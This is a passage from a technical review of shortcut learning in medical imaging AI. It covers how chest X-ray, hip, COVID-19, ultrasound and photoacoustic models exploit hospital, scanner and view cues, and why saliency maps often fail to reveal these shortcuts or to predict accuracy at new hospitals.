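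The saliency maps were less informative than the masking. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP because of Sun and colleagues' results with it. For enlarged hearts, SHAP marked pacemakers as well as the heart, a shortcut that a doctor can understand. On images without lungs, it often marked areas near the edge that contained nothing recognisable. Such a map can show that something is wrong, but it doesn't show a developer what to remove from the training data.

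The masking test can also miss a shortcut inside the relevant anatomy. In retinal photographs, doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, relative to the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. On Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 such photographs, networks had an AUC of 0.78 when trained and tested on the disc alone and 0.58 when trained and tested without it, so they appeared to use the right structure. The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the test images with glaucoma. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. These networks evidently responded to size, although a saliency map that marked the disc would have looked correct. Networks trained on full photographs might behave differently, because those images had no mask edge to indicate size.

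### Adding a disease to an X-ray

One can also add something to an image and see which predictions change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text description and returns an edited X-ray of the same person with the requested finding. The program combines RoentGen, an existing generator of chest X-rays, with an image-editing method built for ordinary photographs.

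A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist checked 800 edited images. About 93% looked realistic. For six findings, the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The rates for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues left both findings out of the later tests.

They then added each of the six findings to disease-free X-rays and recorded how four existing models changed their predictions for the other five. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should change those predictions little. All four models changed their predictions in response to unrelated findings. In ELIXR-B, a large general-purpose X-ray model, unrelated edits raised scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (edema) by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores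 for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

The models seem to have learned that a patient with one visible disease is likely to have others. This shortcut is less specific than a hospital tag, and the test covers every pair of diseases on the list, so nobody had to suspect a particular pair to find it. For one of the models, Cooke and colleagues also compared saliency maps before and after the edits. When the model's score for a disease rose, the map marked the added finding rather than the place where that disease would normally appear. The maps helped to explain the fault, but only after the edits had exposed it.

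Percentile changes can exaggerate the problem. If a model gives most healthy people a 1% to 3% chance of pneumonia, a rise from 1% to 3% moves a patient from the bottom of the ranking to near the top but has little practical effect. Some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart may also have been correct, since an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show edema, which is medically plausible, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show any other finding.

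Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same source.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
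| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on PadChest, which neither model was trained on, were mostly smaller than those on the NIH images, and the result for lung masses was slightly worse. The new model no longer raised its scores for most unrelated diseases, but it tended to underestimate a second disease when it detected a first, because every edited training image had exactly one requested finding. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image.

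The editing program may also leave traces that radiologists can't see but a network can, so a changed prediction could result from the editing rather than the disease. Running the program on the same X-rays but asking it to add no new finding would help separate the two.

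## What happens when a medical imaging model moves to another hospital

When a model moves to another hospital, the machines, patients and working habits all change at once. Some of these changes only make the new images harder to classify. Others mean that a shortcut the model learned from the old hospital's data no longer works.

### What differs between hospitals

Scanners differ in their detectors and noise, and the software that turns raw measurements into images also varies. CT images, for example, vary with slice thickness and with the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. Hospitals store images with different compression and brightness scales. Technicians also place their own markers in the image, usually letters or metal tokens that show the patient's left or right side.

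The view used for a chest X-ray often depends on how ill the patient is. For people who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. For someone too ill to leave the ward, a technician uses a portable machine and takes the picture from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A network that recognises the view therefore has some information about the patient's condition that does not come from the lungs.

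A model can also rely on signs of treatment. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) note in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that many X-rays showing air around the lungs also show the chest tube that treats it. A model that had learned to detect tubes could miss patients in an emergency department who don't have one yet. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, testing the model at another hospital might not reveal this problem.

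Zech and colleagues used X-rays from three sources with very different patients: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. About 80% of its X-rays with a recorded machine type came from portable machines, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Labelling also contributed to the gap, because an X-ray at Mount Sinai counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Moving a model between these hospitals therefore involves covariate shift, label shift and concept shift together.

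### When the hospital predicts the disease

Developers often pool data from several hospitals to get a larger and more varied training set. If the hospitals have very different disease rates, the pooled data contain a new shortcut, because the hospital predicts the label.

Suppose that a share $a$ of the pneumonia cases and a share $b$ of the other images come from the hospital with more pneumonia. A model that knows only the hospital ranks a case above a non-case when the case comes from that hospital and the non-case doesn't. When both come from the same hospital, it has to guess. Its AUC is

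$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other images came from Mount Sinai. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. That is higher than the 0.750 they measured for a network they trained and tested on NIH images.

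A network can easily exploit this, because it can tell where an X-ray was taken. One network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

The table gives the AUC for pneumonia of three networks with the same design.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
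| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the same images were separated by hospital, so that identifying the hospital could not improve its predictions. The pooled score was therefore a poor guide to its performance at any site, including Indiana.

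Pooling did not necessarily make the network worse. The pooled network had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Three of the five comparisons between a network's own hospitals and a new one showed a statistically significant drop in AUC.

Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence that networks used the hospital as a shortcut when they controlled the disease rates in an experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals. The values in the column for the hospital alone come from the formula above.

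| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the pooled and Indiana results were almost the same. As the rates diverged in either direction, the pooled AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The rise is good evidence of the shortcut, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals of the five Indiana results overlap.

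The well-known maps in this study, which highlight a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, explain the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia. They show that the token could reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The token also wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in the network's last grid were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. To make the token stand out, Zech and colleagues had to subtract the average of each map, which removes the evidence that all regions share.

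Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted brightness and distinctive text.

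### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A hospital's routines can also help a model predict a diagnosis, since doctors order X-rays differently when they suspect a fracture. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. The networks predicted all 20 to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its brand and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture itself.

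Badgeley and colleagues exposed the model's shortcuts without images from a second hospital. They chose test images so that fracture was equally likely across kinds of patient, and then across kinds of procedure.

| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 |
| Patient traits balanced | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital procedures balanced | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than chance. They conclude that these variables were the main source of its fracture predictions. That is a fair inference about this network, based on the balanced test sets rather than heatmaps, but it doesn't show that networks can't learn to detect hip fractures. Balancing may also have left cases that are harder to tell apart, such as fractures and other painful hips that doctors X-rayed urgently, so the loss of shortcuts may not explain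 the whole drop.

Some of the variables, such as age, are real risk factors, and using them improves predictions. When Badgeley and colleagues gave a model the patient data along with the image, the AUC rose to 0.86, and adding the hospital data raised it to 0.91. But a doctor who reads the score of an image-only network may count the same fact twice. If a patient's age triples the odds of a fracture and the network has already inferred the age from the image, a doctor who triples the odds again will overestimate them threefold.

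### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Zech's pooled data included patients with and without pneumonia from each hospital. But many early COVID-19 detectors learned from data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

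The first of two datasets combined 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 positive ones, which volunteers had gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The second drew on 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its negatives came from a single hospital and its positives from several, and the two groups were from different years, although having images from one region and one research team should have made it a fairer test.

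Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If performance is measured as the AUC above 0.5, a nearly perfect network would fall to an AUC of about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on images from the first.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks generalised no better. Differences in labels could also have contributed, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some positive patients may have had normal lungs, while images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so label differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

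Their saliency maps used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many real images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left and right markers, the lower corners, the diaphragm or the shoulders. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the density of the lungs, which is medically sensible, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

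The researchers then edited images to test the cues these findings suggested. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely or never had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

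The maps were useful here because they marked recognisable things that someone could move. The edits are convincing evidence about these cues, although they involved very few images. DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, because half of it disappeared on new data and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. Patient position differed in a similar way in both, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in images from new hospitals. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

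Their result is also a warning about external tests. A large drop in performance at the new hospital is strong evidence of a problem, but a small drop doesn't rule one out, because the same shortcut could work there too.

Some common remedies also fail when the source and the label match perfectly. One of them trains a network to ignore anything that reveals the source, but here the network would have to ignore the disease as well. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek says that techniques that help with weaker associations do not work in this case.

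### External tests in 2025 and 2026

Models still commonly perform worse when they move to another hospital. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* that the AUC often falls by 0.05 to 0.10 at new centres. EAGLE, which predicts a mutation in lung cancer from stained tissue, is one exception. Its AUC was about 0.85 on internal data, 0.87 on external data, and 0.89 on new cases in a trial run of its use in practice.

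Many studies don't measure how much a model's performance drops at another hospital. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* by Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) reviews 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and finds that most used heatmaps or similar explanations, while external tests were limited and inconsistently reported. Several of the studies with accuracy above 90% had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

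In May, Wang (2026) published a more systematic comparison, *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*. Wang trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each of four public datasets to distinguish benign from malignant lumps, and tested them on all four, with five random seeds. No patient's images appeared in both the training and test parts of a dataset. Each network received either the whole image or a crop around the lump.

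| Network and input | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, whole image | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| Convolutional, crop | 0.859 | 0.735 |
| Transformer, whole image | 0.719 | 0.666 |
| Transformer, crop | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Average | 0.801 | 0.719 |

Results for individual pairs of datasets varied widely around these averages. The transformer with crops reached 0.905 when trained on BUS-BRA, the largest dataset, and tested on BUSI. With whole images, it reached only 0.513 on BUSI when trained on BUS-UCLM, which has 264 images of lumps and only 38 patients. Leaving out every test that involved BUS-UCLM raised the average external AUC to 0.761, still below the internal average. A single external test could therefore have suggested that this kind of model was excellent or barely better than chance.

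Cropping helped both networks on new data, probably because it removed surroundings and on-screen text that vary between sources. The cropping relied on lump positions that people had already marked, so the result applies to a tool that assesses a known lump, not one that searches for lumps. The transformer's advantage over the convolutional network may partly come from its larger input images.

Wang also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic. On external data, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.150. Temperature scaling can't restore the lost AUC because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

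In the example maps, the convolutional network tended to respond to small areas in or near the lump, and the transformer to broader areas. Wang cautions that the maps are only supporting evidence and don't establish what caused a prediction. Some of the difference may also come from the saliency methods, since the convolutional network's maps were made with Grad-CAM and the transformer's with occlusion. All the examples were cropped images, so the maps could show little far from the lump.

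### Dividing a loss between scanners and annotators

A hospital can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether to adjust the images or agree on new labelling rules. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) propose a way to divide the drop between differences in the images and differences in labelling. They apply it to models that segment, or outline, brain lesions in images of people with multiple sclerosis.

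The method estimates how well the model would do if only the images had changed, if only the annotations had changed, and if both had. Let $\Delta_{\text{img}}$, $\Delta_{\text{ann}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{both}}$ be the losses in these three cases. Changing the images first and the annotations second may give a different split from the reverse order, so the method averages over both orders, as Shapley values do for the inputs of a model. The share of the images is

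$$\phi_{\text{img}}=\tfrac12\big[\Delta_{\text{img}}+(\Delta_{\text{both}}-\Delta_{\text{ann}})\big]$$

Suppose new images alone lower accuracy by 6 points, new annotations alone lower it by 2, and both together lower it by 10. The images then account for ½(6 + (10 − 2)) = 7 points of the drop, and the annotations account for the other 3.

No hospital has data in which only one of these things has changed, so the method imitates such data by reweighting test examples from the original source. A second network learns to tell old images from new ones, and the method gives more weight to old images that look like new ones. Another network does the same for annotations, given the images.

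Gordaliza and colleagues used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines drawn by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained the model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained it on scans from three centres and tested it on scans from the fourth. They measured accuracy with the F1 score and the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives the mean contribution to the loss in percent, with its standard deviation.

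| Change | Cause | Dice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotator | Annotations | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| New annotator | Images | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre | Annotations | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| New centre | Images | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

In both experiments, the larger share goes to the cause that the researchers intended to change, which is encouraging. But most of the standard deviations exceed the means, so the split for any particular hospital could be very different. When only the annotator changes, the images should account for almost nothing, but their share was 5.8% when measured by F1 score. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have outlined different cases, but errors in the estimates could have the same effect. They recommend checking the method on artificial data with a known right answer.

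More basically, reweighting needs old images that resemble the new ones. If a network can identify the hospital almost perfectly, as it could with Zech's X-rays, hardly any old images look like the new ones, and reweighting them cannot show how the model would behave at the new hospital. The method is therefore least reliable when the scanners differ most clearly. A performance loss attributed to annotations may also mean only that the new annotator draws lesions differently, not that the model is less useful.

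### Four devices of the same model

Scanners of the same model may still differ from one another. In October 2026, news reports described AI models that could recognise which photoacoustic scanner had produced an image. The reports were based on *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* by Bender, Knopp and colleagues (June 2026). Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light.

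Four devices of the same commercial model differed in noise, laser energy, probe membrane and broken or mistimed sensors. The main experiments used images of 295 people's calves, taken with two of these devices. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs.

The first attempt to clean the images repaired the signals of faulty sensors, reduced noise and aligned the depth of the skin. This lowered a measure of how strongly the images depended on the device from 0.440 to 0.189, but the same measure for disease was only about 0.04. A network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even from patches 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with several laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

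Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the disease while varying how strongly it was correlated with which of two devices produced the image. A correlation of 0.5 meant that 75% of the training images from one device and 25% from the other showed patients with the disease. The networks' AUCs, reported in a supplement, depend heavily on whether the test images have the same correlation.

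| Correlation in training | Same link in test | No link in test | Reversed link in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The network trained with a perfect link behaved exactly like a model that uses only the device. On test images with a correlation of 0.5, for example, its AUC was 0.75, the same value the formula for pooled hospitals gives. The more realistic rows are also worrying, because a stronger link raised the internal score but lowered the score on balanced images.

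Only one of the two devices was a version with European approval, so devices of the same version might differ less. Each disease network also had only 96 training images, and the disease was hard to detect, which made the networks more likely to use the device as a cue.

analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a test called PathoROB, which covered 20 pathology foundation models (large networks that developers adapt to many tasks) and tissue from 34 medical centres. Larger models trained on more varied data and models that combine images with text reports gave the best results, but the internal features of all 20 models still contained traces of the hospital.

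### Why a scanner may leave no mark on a map

A heatmap compares parts of an image with each other, so it shows localized cues well but may not reveal a scanner's signature, which can be spread across the whole image.

A network can identify which scanner produced an image by combining differences that are almost useless in any single pixel. For example, one scanner might make every pixel in a 224 by 224 image brighter than another scanner does, by 2% of the pixel's standard deviation. If pixels vary independently, a single pixel identifies the scanner with an AUC of only 0.506, while the average of all 50,176 pixels has an AUC above 0.999. Real pixels vary together, so a real network would need a larger difference or a subtler pattern, but it could still combine information across pixels in this way.

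Suppose a disease score of 9 is made up of 6 points from the scanner's brightness, spread evenly over the image, and 3 points from a lesion of 100 pixels. A saliency map that divides the score correctly gives each lesion pixel 0.03 and each other pixel about 0.0001. The lesion is then about 250 times as bright as its surroundings on the map, so a viewer would see only the disease marked, although two-thirds of the score came from the scanner.

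Occlusion has the same difficulty. If a square hides one of 49 equal blocks, the score falls by 3.12 when the block contains the lesion and by 0.12 when it doesn't. The result is even more misleading if the network can recognise the scanner from any single block, because hiding one block then leaves 48 others that reveal the scanner, and its part of the score doesn't change. Zech's hospital classifier was close to this case, since most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

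Some methods, such as integrated gradients, produce scores that add up to the prediction, so one can sum the scores outside the lesion instead of looking at the colours. In this example the sum would be almost 6 points, provided the baseline represents an image without the scanner's added brightness. But one can't tell from the sum whether those points came from the scanner, the patient's build or a disease that affects the whole organ.

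Many scanner effects appear in a particular part of the image. Chang and colleagues mention heatmaps that mark the outline of the CT table. Bender and colleagues averaged HiResCAM maps over a balanced test set and found that the maps can show part of a device's signature. As the link between device and disease grew stronger, the maps shifted from the middle of the tissue towards noisy areas deep in the image and above the skin. With a perfect link, the maps showed an arc that matched a known noise pattern.

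Saliency maps succeeded here, but under unusually good conditions. The researchers had already described the noise, the anatomy was in nearly the same place in every image, and they could subtract the maps of a network trained without the shortcut. Since small patches of tissue also identified the device, the arc was probably only the most visible part of its signature.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examined photoacoustic images of 147 people's calves, from which a network could recognise a person's sex with an AUC of 0.75. When the disease was more common in one sex in the training data, the AUC for the disease dropped by up to 0.21 on balanced test data. A saliency map that marked the calf muscle would not show whether the network had found signs of disease or of sex.

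This limits the case for using explanations when there are no external data. *Translating AI to Clinical Practice* (2023) recommends them then because an internal test set has the same bias as the training set. A saliency map can identify a suspicious cue in that situation, as it did with the COVID-19 markers. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the model could still be relying on a cue spread over the whole image.

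Researchers can look for such cues without a saliency map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, the property it responds to is a potential shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. It can detect a difference that covers every pixel, but only if someone has thought to train a detective for it.

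## Whether looking at the right anatomy predicts accuracy on new data

When a saliency map marks the lungs as a model diagnoses pneumonia, developers often infer that the model has learned what pneumonia looks like and will therefore work at other hospitals. If this inference is sound, models whose maps agree better with anatomy should also be more accurate on new data. There are exceptions, because traces that a scanner leaves in its images can influence a prediction without showing on the map. But the inference could still be right often enough to be useful, and researchers can test it by comparing the maps and accuracy of many models.

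### Similar maps on CT scans from another source

Kerber, Hepp and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based age estimation from clinical Computed Tomography image data*, draw a cautious version of the inference from looking at the right anatomy to accuracy on new data. They trained a network to estimate age from CT scans of the chest and abdomen, using 1,653 scans of emergency patients at the University Hospital of Tübingen. The average error was 5.76 years in cross-validation, where each fifth of the scans serves in turn as the test set. It was 6.50 years on 421 scans from a public collection of cancer patients without active disease.

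Kerber and colleagues made their maps with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature grid by the model's response when only the area marked by that grid is visible. The maps mostly highlighted the lower spine and the abdominal aorta, which both change with age. Maps for the public scans looked similar. The team suggests the model may therefore have used similar regions on both sets, but warns that explanations can mislead.

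The error of 6.50 years, not the maps, is the evidence that the model transferred fairly well. The model underestimated people's age by about half a year on average in cross-validation and by about three years on the public scans, probably partly because the public scans came from older people, whose age it tended to underestimate. The maps gave no sign of this change, because a map that marks the spine can't show that the predicted age is three years too low. Three of the study's four authors had also helped to compile the public collection, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

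In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that their network's relevance maps matched areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, although their experiments also showed signs of dataset bias.

### A test with reversed correlations

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to confirm the inference and ended up doubting it. They built datasets in which a shortcut predicted the label during training and pointed the other way at test time. They then used masks that mark the relevant part of each image to train networks in five ways:

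- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees an intact background.
- ActDiff, their own method, shows the network each image with and without a shuffled background and penalizes differences between the internal features.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those features whether the background was shuffled, and trains the classifier to fool it.
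- GradMask penalizes the input gradient of the difference between the two class scores wherever it falls outside the mask.
- Right for the Right Reasons, or RRR, applies a similar penalty to the gradient of the summed log probabilities.

If $h(x)$ is the list of internal features for image $x$, ActDiff minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big\lVert h(x_{\text{shuffled}})-h(x)\big\rVert_2$$

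where $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. All five methods use the masks only in training. At test time, the networks receive ordinary images.

Viviano and colleagues measured how well a map agreed with a mask by selecting the map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained, and computing the IoU of the two regions. Because the regions are the same size, an IoU of $J$ means that a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the selected pixels lies inside the mask. For example, an IoU of 0.40 means that about 57% of them are inside.

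In the first task, which used artificial images, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. A small box always appeared in the bottom left corner with one cross and in the bottom right corner with two, and the test images reversed this rule. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0, so it ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round. Masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training all learned to count crosses. GradMask and RRR trained unstably but did better than the ordinary network. Across all the training runs, networks with a higher IoU also had a higher AUC, as the inference predicts. Masked training was one exception, because its maps still marked the box although the network no longer depended on it to answer correctly.

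The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest and the NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and in the test set the proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The third task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which again had a 90% link to the label in training that was reversed in the test set. The masks were boxes that doctors drew around the signs of pneumonia.

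The table gives averages over ten random seeds. The first row shows ordinary networks trained and tested on data without a shortcut, and the other rows show networks trained with the shortcut.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU, input gradient | Site: IoU, integrated gradients | View: AUC | View: IoU, input gradient | View: IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
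| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The shortcut lowered the ordinary network's AUC from 0.93 to 0.70 in the site task. A model that used only the hospital would have scored 0.10 on the reversed test set, so the network had clearly learned something about hearts as well. In the view task, its AUC of 0.20 was much closer to that of a model that used only the beam direction.

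Masked training gave the best AUC in the site task, 0.77, but the IoU of its input-gradient maps fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38. The IoU of its integrated-gradients maps rose from 0.33 to 0.38, so the direction of the change depends on the saliency method. The contrast between AUC and IoU was sharpest for ActDiff in the view task, where AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU of the integrated-gradients maps fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The share of top pixels inside the doctors' boxes therefore dropped from about 10% to 4%. One passage in the paper describes a small rise in ActDiff's IoU, but the published scores fell for all three saliency methods tested, including occlusion. GradMask had the best input-gradient IoU in the view task, but its AUC was no better than chance.

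The failure also appears in the site data without a shortcut, where hospital and disease are not linked. There, GradMask raised the integrated-gradients IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Viviano and colleagues also averaged the saliency maps of correct and incorrect predictions separately. The two averages looked obviously different in the artificial task, but they saw no clear difference on the X-rays.

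### How far the result reaches

These experiments show that a network can become much more accurate on shifted data without its maps looking better, and that its maps can look better while its accuracy stays at chance. The evidence that maps and accuracy are unrelated is weaker. The rank correlation between AUC and integrated-gradients IoU is 0.67 across the six networks trained with the site shortcut and −0.31 for the view shortcut. Six networks are too few to establish either figure, but the site results would fit a weak positive relationship.

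The masks are part of the difficulty. A circle that removes only the edges of an X-ray leaves the ribs, the spine and much else besides the heart. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an NIH X-ray are enough alone to identify its source, so the circle must have contained plenty of evidence about the hospital. All of a network's top pixels could therefore fall inside the circle even if it relied on the shortcut. The boxes in the pneumonia task are too narrow. They mark only the opacities, so a map that highlights healthy lung tissue for comparison counts as wrong. On average, ActDiff's maps seemed to move towards the lungs even as they overlapped less with the boxes.

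The artificial task had neither problem, because the shortcut was in a known place, well away from the crosses, and the masks followed the crosses closely. The inference worked there for most methods, which suggests that it requires the shortcut to occupy its own part of the image. Hospital text markers do, but image contrast and beam direction don't.

ActDiff's large gain may also not have come from its penalty. In a follow-up with a wider range of settings, the best $\lambda$ for the view task was about one trillionth, and the AUC was still 0.71. Viviano and colleagues suggest that even tiny penalties are powerful when the masks are small, but a penalty this weak should have almost no effect on training. The learning rate, nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, is one of several other possible causes. The AUC rose while the IoU fell whatever the cause, but this is weak evidence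 about the value of directing a network's attention. The RRR rows are also weak evidence, because the search for settings chose the smallest penalty allowed.

The shifts were also extreme, since a 90% correlation rarely reverses in real hospitals. The datasets were small, with 5,542 training images for the site task and 2,696 for the view task. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that no relationship exists.

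In the main experiments, the researchers chose $\lambda$ and the learning rate using validation images that had the same reversed link as the test images. When they repeated the experiments with validation images that matched the training data, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.96 in validation and 0.64 in the site test. GradMask scored 0.98 and 0.74, and masked training scored 0.93 and 0.78. In the view task, every method scored below 0.5 on the test set. A developer who wants to steer a network away from a shortcut therefore needs some data in which the shortcut fails, and can use that data to measure accuracy directly.

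### How well maps locate disease

The inference also assumes that researchers can tell from a saliency map which parts of an image a model relies on. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared maps from eight saliency methods with doctors' markings on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of air around the lungs and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The maps were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the disease, and recall is the share of the disease's pixels that the map highlights. The area summarizes both over all possible cut-offs for counting a pixel as highlighted.

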